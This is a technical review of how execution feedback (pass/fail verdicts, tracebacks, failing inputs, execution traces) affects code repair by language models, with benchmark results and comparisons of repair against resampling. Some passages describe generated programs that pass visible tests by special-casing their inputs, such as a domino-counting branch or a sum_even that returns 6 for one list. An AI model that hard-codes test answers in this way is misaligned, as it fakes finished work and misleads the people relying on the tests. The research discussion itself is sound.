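# Execution traces and test outcomes as feedback for code repair by language models

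## The repair loop and the kinds of feedback a failed program can return

Large language models often write programs that fail their tests. Code repair means turning such a program into a correct one. A common way to automate it is to run the program, return the outcome to the model and ask for another version. The model may be told only that the program failed. The feedback may also include the interpreter's error message, the failing input and the expected output, or an execution trace, which is a log of the lines that ran and the values that the variables held.

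Developers of repair systems disagree about how much execution detail to show the model. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) describes some systems that record variable values for every type of failure and have the model check them piece by piece, and others that return a lightly processed error message. Most of the controlled comparisons used models from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are evidence of how kinds of feedback differ for those models, but a poor guide to how well a model of late 2026 repairs code.

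### Unit tests and the loop

A unit test runs code on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected output. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, write a set of tests as pairs (i_k, o_k) of inputs and outputs. A program P passes when P(i_k) = o_k for every k. In Python, a test is often one line beginning with `assert`, which raises an error only if the condition after it is false.

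The case for judging generated code by tests rather than by its resemblance to a reference solution goes back to Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Many different programs can do the same job, and incorrect programs from their model, Codex, often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. Tests can also mislead, because they check a program's behaviour on only a few inputs. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to an existing benchmark, almost all the pass rates of the models it evaluated fell, by up to 19.3% for a single sampled program.

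In a repair loop, the model reads the task description and writes a program, and a test harness runs it on the tests. If they all pass, the loop stops. If one fails, the harness adds a message about the outcome to the prompt, and the model writes a revised version, which goes through the same tests. The loop also stops at a preset limit. Chen and colleagues allowed ten turns for their Self-Debugging method, which they ran with Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarCoder, although most successful repairs came within three. In *Debug like a Human*, Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024) set the same limit for their system LDB (Large Language Model Debugger), which they ran with GPT-3.5, CodeLlama and StarCoder. Adnan and Kuhn, who used four Qwen2.5 models, allowed five repair attempts after the initial program.

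### Visible and hidden tests

The repair loop shows the model some of the tests, so a fair evaluation needs others that the model has not seen. Zhong and colleagues therefore describe a task as a triple (Q, T_v, T_h), where Q is the task description, T_v the visible tests, and T_h the hidden tests. The model may see the inputs and expected outputs of the visible tests during repair. The hidden tests check the final program.

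An example from the Self-Debugging prompts shows what can go wrong without T_h. The task is to count the ways to cover a 3 × n board with dominoes, and the visible test checks n = 2, where the answer is 3. The program passes because it has a branch that returns 3 when n is 2. For n = 3 it returns 4, but the correct answer is 0, because the board has nine squares and each domino covers two. Passing the visible test is therefore weak evidence that the task is finished. To account for this, once a program passes the only visible test, the chat version of the Self-Debugging loop prompts the model to judge whether the code is correct and gives it one more chance to change it. The new version replaces the old one only if it also passes the test.

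In practice, the division is less clean than the triple suggests. In Adnan and Kuhn's experiments on contest problems, when a program failed a hidden test, the model received a message saying only that a hidden test had failed, without the test's contents. On other benchmarks they made every test visible and used the same tests to guide the repair and grade it, so a program could score high by fitting the tests without doing the task.

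Five benchmarks recur in this research, and what the model may see can change from one study to the next.

- HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues released, has 164 hand-written Python problems with 7.7 tests each on average; Zhong and colleagues showed their models only the tests in the task description, while Adnan and Kuhn made all tests visible.
- MBPP has a test set of 500 Python problems with three tests each, and both Self-Debugging and LDB show the first test and hide the other two.
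- TransCoder asks for translations of C++ functions into Python (560 of them in the Self-Debugging experiments, with ten tests each), and both methods make all the tests visible, since anyone can obtain the expected outputs by running the original C++.
- BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks with complex instructions and calls to many different functions, and Adnan and Kuhn made all its tests visible.
- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects problems from programming contests with about 17 tests each; its own repair exercise shows the model an exception message or a failing test, while Adnan and Kuhn showed only the public tests.

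These are all oracle tests, meaning that they come with the benchmark and the studies treat their expected outputs as correct. A model can also write its own tests, but their expected outputs may be wrong.

### One bug at every layer

Take a function that should add up the even numbers in a list. The model has got the condition the wrong way round.

```
1  def sum_even(numbers):
2      total = 0
3      for x in numbers:
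4          if x % 2 == 1:
5              total += x
6      return total
```

The function fails the test `assert sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 6` because it adds the odd numbers, 1 and 3, and returns 4. Adnan and Kuhn use the same mistake to explain how a wrong answer differs from a crash. The prompt used to teach LDB's models to debug contains a similar mistake, in a function that selects even elements when the task requires odd ones.

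The least a loop can return is the verdict, which tells the model whether the program passed and nothing else. In the wording that Self-Debugging uses on MBPP, the model receives:

```
The code above is wrong. Please fix it.
```

Feedback that contains only the verdict "wrong" is the same for every wrong program on every task, so the model has only the task description and its own code to help it find the mistake. The verdict is still useful, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both tended to be overconfident in their first version when Chen, Lin and colleagues had them judge their own programs without running tests.

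The next layer is the error message, which in Python usually comes with a traceback, the interpreter's report of the lines that were active when the error occurred. Suppose the function sits in a file `solution.py` and the test on line 3 of another file. The model receives:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "test_sum_even.py", line 3, in <module>
    assert sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 6
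AssertionError
```

This is an assertion failure. The only line in the traceback is from the test, and it would be the same wherever the mistake in `sum_even` was, because the function had returned a value before the assertion failed. The traceback includes the input and the expected output because the test has both on one line, but it doesn't include the value that the function actually returned.

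A crash looks different. Suppose the model had instead written `if numbers % 2 == 0:` on line 4, testing the whole list where it meant a single element:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "test_sum_even.py", line 3, in <module>
    assert sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 6
  File "solution.py", line 4, in sum_even
    if numbers % 2 == 0:
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for %: 'list' and 'int'
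```

The traceback now identifies the faulty line inside the program. Python can do this because dividing a list by a number breaks a rule of the language, whereas adding up odd numbers does not. The traceback shows where the program stopped, which may not be where the mistake is. If line 2 were `total = None`, for example, the program would crash on line 5. Even so, a crash usually gives the model somewhere to start. Assertion failures also make up most of the failures that remain after repair loops. In Adnan and Kuhn's runs with Qwen2.5, they accounted for 79% of the failures left on BigCodeBench after five repair attempts.

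Failure detail adds what the bare traceback lacked. It consists of the failing input, the expected output, and the actual output or error message. In the layout of the Self-Debugging prompts for MBPP, the original bug gives:

```
With the above function, sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 4. The assertion is
"assert sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 6". So the code does not pass the
assertion. Please fix it.
```

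Several different faults could make a function return 4 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. It might be adding 1 and 3, as a reader may guess, but it might also be skipping the 2 and adding only the last element, or counting the elements of the list.

To tell them apart, the loop can add selected variable values from inside the run. LDB does this by cutting the run into basic blocks, straight runs of statements with one entry and one exit, and printing the variables before and after each block as comments. A selection in that style, confined to the two moments at which the total changes, would add these lines to the failure detail:

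```
# x=1 total=0
total += x
# x=1 total=1

# x=3 total=1
total += x
# x=3 total=4
```

The function visibly adds 1 and then 3, which rules out the guess about a skipped 2 or a count of elements. But a person or a rule had to choose these two moments, and a different choice could have missed the fault.

A full recorded trace avoids the choice by logging every line as it runs:

```
line 2: total = 0          | total=0
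line 3: for x in numbers:  | x=1 total=0
line 4: if x % 2 == 1:     | x=1 total=0
line 5: total += x         | x=1 total=1
line 3: for x in numbers:  | x=2 total=1
line 4: if x % 2 == 1:     | x=2 total=1
line 3: for x in numbers:  | x=3 total=1
line 4: if x % 2 == 1:     | x=3 total=1
line 5: total += x         | x=3 total=4
line 3: for x in numbers:  | x=4 total=4
line 4: if x % 2 == 1:     | x=4 total=4
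line 3: for x in numbers:  | end of list
line 6: return total       | returned 4
```

After line 4 runs with x=2, the next entry is line 3 again, so the program skipped an even number that it should have added. The trace therefore shows the fault on the line that contains it. However, the trace has thirteen entries for a six-line function and a list of four numbers. A loop over ten thousand elements would produce a trace too long for most prompts, which is why systems differ in how they lay out and shorten their traces.

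Even with this log, the model has to find the error in line 4 itself, by comparing the recorded values with the task description and judging that 2 belonged in the sum. It can also work without a log, by predicting what each line would do and writing that down. Self-Debugging's "trace" feedback is a predicted trace of this kind. The test result is its only observation from the actual run, and a model that misunderstands its own code can repeat the misunderstanding in the trace.

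### What counts as an improvement

Most studies score models by pass@1, the share of tasks on which a single program from the model passes the tests that judge it. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues (2021) generated n programs per task (they used 200), counted the c that passed, and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

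1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all failures. When k = 1, the fraction equals (n − c)/n and the whole expression reduces to c/n, the proportion of programs that passed.

Jain and colleagues compute pass@1 after repair on the final program, whether that is the model's first attempt or its repaired one. This measure is more generous than ordinary pass@1, which allows only one attempt. On LiveCodeBench problems of medium difficulty, GPT-4-Turbo rose from 24.5% to 36.9% with repair, and Gemini-Pro only from 8.5% to 9.4%. A second try would have solved some of the problems even without feedback. Extra tries alone raised Codex's score on HumanEval in 2021 from 28.8% with one sample per problem to 70.2% with a hundred.

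A fair test of repair compares it with resampling, which generates new programs from the task description, and gives both the same number of generations. For example, if a model solves a task on 30% of independent attempts, six fresh attempts contain at least one correct program with probability 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. A repair loop that uses six generations on one program and ends up correct 60% of the time doubles the model's single-attempt rate but does worse than resampling.

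*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repair with plain sampling, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on APPS, a large collection of programming problems. It divided the pass rate with repair by the pass rate of plain sampling at the same budget, so a value above 1 favours repair. Repair did not always win, especially at small budgets, and it was hard to predict when it would. Adnan and Kuhn ran a similar control on 1,014 BigCodeBench cases in which a Qwen2.5 model still failed an assertion after its initial program and all five repairs. Six fresh calls per case, with no feedback, solved 227 of them. A new feedback format that solved the same number would have seemed to improve on the old loop, but would have been no better than sampling without feedback. Even with equal numbers of calls, repair uses somewhat more tokens because each prompt includes the failed program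 and its feedback.

Two questions apply to each layer of feedback. The first is how much it improves repair compared with the previous layer and with resampling at the same budget. The second is when it leads the model to fit the inputs it was shown instead of the task. For example, a version of `sum_even` that returns 6 whenever it receives [1, 2, 3, 4] passes the visible test, and the failure detail contains all the information a model needs to write it.

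## How much each kind of feedback can say about a fault

Adnan and Kuhn compare the kinds of feedback using information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. They treat the fault as a single unknown line L among the n lines of a program, and calculate how far a verdict, an output or a trace could narrow the search for it. The trace ranks highest, but the ranking depends on whether the reader also has the program's text, as a model in a repair loop does.

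### Bits of uncertainty about a line

The entropy of L, written H(L), is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the faulty line. It equals log₂ n when all n lines are equally likely to be at fault, and it is lower when some lines are more suspicious than others. For example, 32 equally suspect lines have an entropy of 5 bits, because five questions that each halve the list will find the faulty one.

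Mutual information is the average amount by which a piece of feedback o reduces that uncertainty:

I(L; o) = H(L) − H(L | o)

Here H(L | o) is the uncertainty that remains after reading o. Adnan and Kuhn's ranking is:

I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

An execution trace carries at least as much information about a fault as the returned value, which carries at least as much as the test verdict. The trace ends with the returned value, and comparing that value with the expected one gives the verdict. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on an observation can increase the information it carries about something else. The verdict is either pass or fail, so it carries at most one bit.

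Suppose a reader knows the test `sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 6` but cannot see the program, and four faults are equally likely. The reader starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which fault the program has.

| Fault | Returned value | Verdict | First sign in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| line 2 is `total = 1` | 7 | fail | the total starts at 1 |
| line 3 loops over `numbers[2:]` | 4 | fail | x starts at 3 |
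| line 4 tests for odd numbers | 4 | fail | the total changes when x is 1 |
| line 5 is `total = x` | 4 | fail | the total is 4, not 6, after x is 4 |

All four programs fail, so the verdict removes none of the uncertainty. The returned value separates the first fault from the other three, which provides 0.81 bits on average. The trace separates all four, which provides the full 2 bits.

Verdicts are especially inefficient when a model tries one repair after another. Adnan and Kuhn imagine 1,000 equally likely candidate edits, exactly one of which is correct. Finding it requires log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. Trying one candidate gives only about 0.011 bits on average, because it almost always fails. A failure rules out only that candidate, which reduces the uncertainty by about 0.0014 bits. Trying the edits one at a time would take about 500 attempts on average, whereas ten questions that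 each halved the list would be enough. A real model assigns higher probabilities to some edits than to others, so most of the guidance in a verdict-only loop has to come from those probabilities.

### From the faulty line to the failed test

A program can contain a fault that causes no test to fail. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, described a method for estimating the probabilities that a section of a program executes, that it affects the program's data, and that the affected data change the output. For a fault to affect the output, the faulty line must run, it must corrupt the program's state (infection), and the corruption must reach the output (propagation).

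The effect of the original bug in `sum_even`, which adds odd numbers instead of even ones, can stop at any of these steps. With an empty list, line 4 never runs. With [0], it runs and wrongly skips the zero, but the total is still 0. With [1, 1, 2], the total is wrong after the first element, but the function returns 2, which happens to be correct. The function returns a wrong answer only for an input such as [1, 2, 3, 4].

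A crash usually interrupts this sequence early. The interpreter stops as soon as an operation breaks a rule of the language, which is often where the state first goes wrong, and the traceback gives that line. However, a bad value can sometimes pass through several operations before one fails on it. An assertion failure appears only after the corruption has reached the output. Its traceback gives the same line of the test for every possible fault, so it has zero mutual information with L. A trace can provide the missing information because it includes the moment of infection, but the reader has to recognise that moment because the log doesn't mark any value as wrong.

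### When the program is already in the prompt

The reader of the four-fault table could not see the program. In a repair loop, the model can. If the program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same run, its text P and the input x completely determine the trace τ. In symbols, H(τ | P, x) = 0, and therefore:

I(L; τ | P, x) = 0

A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the whole trace and the returned value from the prompt, so providing either would add no information in Shannon's sense. Adnan and Kuhn state their inequality for a fixed program and test, but a fixed program has only one trace on a given input, whichever line is at fault. The ranking therefore makes sense for a reader who has to infer the fault without the code, as in the table, but doesn't carry over directly to a model that has the code.

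Unlike an execution trace, the expected output doesn't follow from the program. It comes from someone who knows what the program should do. If a task description asks for the sum of "the even elements", for example, that could also mean the elements at even positions, counted from zero, and 4 would then be the correct result for [1, 2, 3, 4]. An expected output of 6 rules out that reading, which a trace could not do. A reader with unlimited reasoning ability could derive the expected output from a complete and unambiguous description, but many descriptions leave gaps. A verdict on a hidden test can also add information about the intended behaviour, because the model can't run the test itself, but it adds at most one bit.

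A trace adds new facts when the run depends on something outside the prompt. A program may read a file, call a web service or use a library whose installed version behaves differently from the one the model knows. Then the program P and input x alone don't determine the trace, and recording it may be the only way to learn, for example, that a column the code treats as numbers contains text.

An execution trace can save computation, because without one a model has to simulate the program to find the fault. Adnan and Kuhn suppose that the model gets each step right with probability 0.98, so its chance of simulating 50 steps without a mistake is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With a trace, it can look up the values and focus on judging them. The example is deliberately simple. It assumes that mistakes are independent, that the model never corrects one, and that it simulates every step, although a model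 that recognises a loop as computing a known formula can skip most of the steps.

### Usable information

Mutual information is a poor measure of this saving, because it assumes a reader for whom computation is free. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on what the reader is able to do. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to the reader. Each rule f takes the feedback o and gives a probability f[o](L) to every line L. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best available rule:

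H_V(L | o) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[o](L)]

The surprise is small when the rule gave the true faulty line a high probability. Usable information is the improvement over having no feedback, written ∅:

I_V(o → L) = H_V(L | ∅) − H_V(L | o)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible rule, but the two can differ greatly if V is limited. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same Shannon information as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader who cannot decrypt it can use almost none of that information. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though, by the data-processing inequality, it cannot create Shannon information. Running a program to obtain its trace similarly makes values that the code and input already implied much easier to read.

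For repair, the relevant quantity is what the trace adds to a prompt that already contains the program and the failing test. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a conditional version of the measure, which counts only the information usable beyond that of another variable. With y* for the expected output, the gain from a trace would be:

H_V(L | P, x, y*) − H_V(L | P, x, y*, τ)

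This can be large even though the corresponding Shannon quantity is zero.

A long trace can also have less usable information than a short extract from it. Adnan and Kuhn give distraction by irrelevant lines as one way this can happen. Xu and colleagues require V to satisfy "optional ignorance", which means the reader must always be able to ignore the feedback and make the same prediction regardless. This keeps I_V from dropping below zero, but it doesn't stop I_V from falling as a trace grows, because a reader that can ignore a whole trace may still be unable to ignore its last 900 lines while using the first 100.

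Even the guarantee that the measure never falls below zero is doubtful for an actual language model, which cannot search V for the best rule and must apply the one its training produced. The guarantee also does not cover individual cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the measure can be negative for a single instance, which means the model would have done better without the input. A trace could therefore help on average but still spoil a particular repair. Adnan and Kuhn use the concept to explain their results but do not estimate it. Estimating it would require programs with known faulty lines and the probability that a model assigns to the right line with and without the trace.

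### How well models predict execution

How much work a trace saves a model depends on how well the model can already predict what the code does when it runs. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested this ability on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, predicted 81% of the outputs correctly, and Code Llama 34B predicted 46%.

On functions this short, later models made far fewer mistakes. *CWM* (2025) reports that Code World Model, which Meta trained partly on execution traces, scored 94.0% on the same output task when it reasoned in ordinary language and 88% when it wrote out a predicted trace line by line. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet on 427 programs, mostly short, with twelve inputs each. Success rates ranged from 85% to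 98%, depending on the model and the type of input. Computation errors were the most common. For example, Gemini counted 96 elements in a list of 100, and Claude failed to work out an MD5 hash, which takes many exact operations to compute. A recorded value could help in such cases, even though it would add no Shannon information, because the program and its input already determine it.

A model that predicts a program's output correctly may still not know the intermediate values, which it needs to find a fault. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng et al., 2026) tested models on several equivalent programs for each of 60 problems. When GPT-5 answered directly, it predicted every output for every version correctly on 84.6% of the problems, but it correctly answered only 19.0% of questions about intermediate states. Asking it to reason step by step raised the second figure to 64.9%. Part of the gap may come from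 the choice of benchmark, because its questions concentrate on difficult points such as nested branches and the ends of loops.

The most recent of these tests also scores outputs and intermediate states separately, on longer runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) has 400 cases built from Python and C++ programs, mainly solutions to programming contests. Each case has a shorter and a longer run of the same program, and two questions about the variables during the longer run. The models could not execute code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with reasoning set to high unless otherwise noted.

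| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside a loop | State after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

On these figures, a recorded trace would save GPT-5.6 Sol little work on a short run and considerably more on a long one, and would save the smaller Qwen model even more. The amount of reasoning matters as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score across all four kinds of question fell from 74.8% to 25.2% when its reasoning was set to the minimum. On one set of cases, which used a routine from the Python graph library NetworkX, the best of the seven settings got 6 of 120 questions right and the other six got none.

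The experiment doesn't establish that the 0.98⁵⁰ argument explains the drop on longer runs, because the longer inputs also changed the branches taken, the size of the numbers and the length of the answers. After adjusting for question type and model, Chen, Bucur and colleagues found no evidence that the total amount of state to track added errors beyond those associated with run length and peak state size. The calculation also predicts far too steep a decline for very long runs. One of their examples loops 1,002 times, and at 98% accuracy per iteration a model would almost never finish without a mistake. To get a thousand-step run right 77% of the time, it would need about 99.97% accuracy per step, or a shortcut.

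Models find whole repositories harder still. In *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 questions about test runs in 12 real Python projects. The median run executed nearly 4,000 lines. Models could browse the code but not run it, and the best of the five, GPT-5.4, answered 37.7% correctly. For single tests, it correctly answered 64% of the questions about exceptions, but only 4 of 59 about dataflow, which asked which assignments supplied the values used later in the run. Answers had to match the recorded ones exactly, but when Taherkhani and colleagues read GPT-5.4's 299 wrong answers, they judged 93% to be substantive errors rather than formatting slips or near misses. In one case, the run contained 44 links between an assignment and a later use, and the model listed 260, many of them in helper functions outside the scope of the question.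 Programmers follow such links when they trace a wrong return value back to the line that produced it, so a recorded trace could save a model the most work after an assertion failure in a large program, where the trace is also longest.

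## Repair with only a pass or fail verdict

A repair loop uses verdicts to determine when to stop and which of several attempts is correct. Without verdicts, if a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts, a random pick from six of them is still right only 30% of the time. Resampling depends on verdicts just as much as repair does, because it also has to identify a correct program.

Stopping once a program passes also protects programs that are already correct. Suppose a model's first program is right on 90% of tasks, and its revisions break 5% of correct programs and fix 20% of wrong ones. Revising everything lowers the score to 87.5%, but revising only the failures raises it to 92%. In Adnan and Kuhn's repair loop with Qwen2.5 models, 7% of repair attempts on BigCodeBench left the program passing fewer tests. The protection depends on accurate tests, though, and a self-generated test with a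 wrong expected output can send a correct program back for repair.

When a program does fail, the verdict prompts another attempt, which may succeed even if the model learns nothing from the failure.

### A retry with the failed program in the prompt

A verdict-only loop, such as Self-Debugging with "simple feedback", differs from resampling only in that its prompt also includes the failed program and a fixed sentence saying that the program is wrong.

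An ideal reasoner could only benefit from seeing the failed program, because it could at least rule that program out. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that language models approximate Thompson sampling, choosing each candidate with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. A model that did this exactly would never resubmit a program that had just failed a repeatable test. But 28% of the repair attempts in Adnan and Kuhn's BigCodeBench loop were identical resubmissions, even though the feedback included expected and actual values.

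Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested verdict-only retries. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models attempted the 378 tasks of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, with up to eight retries after a failure. In one condition, each retry repeated the original prompt. In another, the prompt also included the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

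| Model | First attempt only | With resampling | With failed program and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 |

The verdict-only loop appeared clearly better than no retry, but it did worse than resampling for the two smaller models and about the same for the 7B model, where the difference was not statistically significant. It also generated more tokens than resampling at every model size. Adding failure detail to the notice made no significant difference.

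Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, meaning that a model shown its own program tends to make small edits instead of trying another approach. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. The extra length of the prompt is a less likely cause, because adding solved examples from other tasks had no detectable effect. DeepSeek-Coder models showed the same pattern. The loss was 13.8 percentage points for the 1.3B model, which solved only 20% of tasks at first, and 4.5 points for the 6.7B model, which solved 61%. The larger model presumably lost less because its first programs were better ones to stay close to.

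İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found a larger gap between resampling and retrying on harder cases. The study used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 combinations of task and model for which eight earlier samples had all failed. With four more generations per case, resampling solved 26 cases, and retries that showed the model only the failing code solved 8.

### Repair and resampling at the same cost

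Richer feedback does not guarantee that repair beats resampling either. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson and colleagues tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 APPS tasks. They gave the model an error message or a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The model then explained what was wrong and wrote a new program.

They counted the cost by treating each run as a tree. The model first writes n_p programs, and if none passes, it writes n_fr explanations for each, every one followed by a repaired program. The budget is therefore:

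k = n_p + n_p × n_fr

Resampling draws the same number of programs, k. This count leaves out the tokens used to write the explanations, so Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison by total tokens, with broadly the same results. To limit computation, they generated one large tree per task and estimated the results for each setting from 1,000 random subtrees.

Repair worked better when the model wrote more initial programs and repaired each one fewer times. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for each APPS task and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent samples. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, the ratio fell to 0.97 against 22 samples. With more initial programs, one is more likely to be close to correct, whereas further repairs of the same program add little. GPT-4's largest gain on APPS was 8%, and Code Llama's on HumanEval was 10%.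 GPT-3.5 gained at most 3% on HumanEval, where its pass rate was already near the ceiling. On APPS it gained only marginally overall, but up to 34% on the hardest problems.

Olausson and colleagues tested whether poor explanations were holding repair back by having stronger models write them. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs passed when it used its own explanations, 20.1% when GPT-3.5 wrote them, and 39.3% when GPT-4 did. On APPS, GPT-4's explanations raised GPT-3.5's rate from 4.7% to 11.5%. In every pairing they tried, repair with the stronger model's explanations beat both ordinary self-repair and resampling at all budgets. But those budgets counted programs or tokens, so they don't reflect that a token from GPT-4 costs more than one from Code Llama.

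In another experiment, sixteen people, nearly all graduate students, explained the faults in 40 programs that GPT-4 had written for APPS tasks. Each program received two human explanations and two from GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed.

| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanation | Human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 |
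| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 33.3 | 52.6 |

Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by human participants. The participants had an advantage because they could read two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own. But GPT-4 often misdiagnosed its own programs even when it had an error message or failing input, and a pass or fail verdict alone would have given it less information.

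### Choosing between refinement and a fresh start

A fixed division of the budget ignores test results that come in during repair. A program that passes nine tests out of ten may be worth repairing several times, while one that passes none may not be worth repairing at all. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of which program to refine as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines without knowing how often each one pays out. Here each program is a machine, and a refinement counts as a win if the new program passes every test. The tradeoff is between refining the most promising program (exploitation) and trying one that has been refined less often (exploration). Every failed refinement also adds a new program to choose from.

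Their algorithm, REx, keeps two numbers for each program: h, the share of tests it passes, and N, the number of times the model has refined it without success. It works as follows:

1. Start with a collection containing only an empty program.
2. For each program in the collection, draw a random number from the distribution Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N), where C is a constant.
3. Ask the model to refine the program with the highest draw, showing it one of that program's failing tests, chosen at random.
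4. Stop if the new program passes every test. Otherwise, add 1 to N for the program just refined, add the new program to the collection with N = 0, and return to step 2.

Refining the empty program means writing a new one from the task description. Both terms containing C are zero for the empty program, so its distribution is Beta(1, 1 + N).

The Beta distribution represents a belief about how likely a refinement is to succeed. For a program in the collection other than the empty one, its mean is:

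(1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N)

Tang and colleagues print 2C in the denominator of the mean, but their distribution gives C. With C = 20, a value that worked well in their experiments, a program that passes eight tests out of ten starts with a mean of 17/22, or 0.77. After twelve failed refinements, the mean falls to 0.5, the same as for a program that passes half the tests and has not yet been refined. Because the choice depends on random draws, a program with a lower mean is still sometimes chosen.

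Tang and colleagues tested REx with GPT-4 on APPS, visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, and finding loop invariants, which are conditions that hold on every pass through a loop and help prove a program correct. They compared it with always refining the best program, expanding the tree level by level, and repairing a fixed number of initial programs in turn. REx needed about half as many model calls as the best earlier method on the hardest APPS problems, and between a fifth and a half as many on loop invariants. It saved no calls on introductory APPS problems. With a large budget, it solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives. The fixed-number method did better on APPS when it started with fewer programs, which complicates the advice to begin with many.

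REx needs a separate result for each test. If a single verdict covered the whole suite, h would be 0 for every failed program. With C = 20, each failed program would start with a mean of about 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the first fresh start, and fresh starts would keep the higher mean until 20 of them had failed. REx would therefore mostly resample at first. Later systems use more information than test scores. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) describes CodeTriage, which learns to choose among proposed edits based on their content.

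### How quickly repeated repair loses value

A simpler rule is to restart after a set number of repairs. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, propose choosing that number from each model's record. (*Scientific Reports* published the work in December 2025 as *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models*.) They define the effectiveness of an attempt as the number of problems solved on it divided by the number still unsolved before it, and fit an exponential curve:

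E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

Here E₀ is the success rate of the initial program, t is the number of repair attempts, and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ attempts. To find when it has fallen by θ percent, they use:

t_θ = ln(100/(100 − θ)) / λ

The result is rounded up to a whole number of attempts.

Adnan and Kuhn fitted the curve to HumanEval results from 18 models, each allowed up to five repairs after its initial program. They report that most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. The fitted half-life was about 0.5 attempts for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The curve fitted three models poorly, including a GPT-4 version that had only 16 problems left after its first attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, which left too few data points to fit.

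Falling effectiveness doesn't by itself show that the loop is getting stuck, because easy problems tend to be solved first. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving half the tasks on any attempt and a 10% chance of solving the others. Even with independent samples, its success rate on the remaining tasks would fall from 45% to 23% and then to 13%. The first drop on the fitted curve is also between two different activities, writing a program and repairing one.

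The restart experiment is better evidence that the loops were getting stuck. Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation when the curve predicted a loss of 50% or 80%, and kept the total at six attempts. All nine models in their results solved more problems with the 80% rule than with uninterrupted repair, and seven did with the 50% rule. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3% with the 50% rule, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B from 84.1% to 92.1%. Some of the other gains amounted to a single problem. The experiment does not show that the calculated moment is the best time to restart, because it only compared restarting with never restarting. Resampling from the beginning might have done as well.

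### Results with stronger models

Newer results support comparing repair with resampling at equal compute, but they don't show that resampling is always better. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gave four models up to five attempts each on HumanEval. Llama 3.1 8B solved slightly more problems with five independent samples than with repair. For the three stronger models, including Llama 4 Scout and a Qwen3 model, repair did at least as well.

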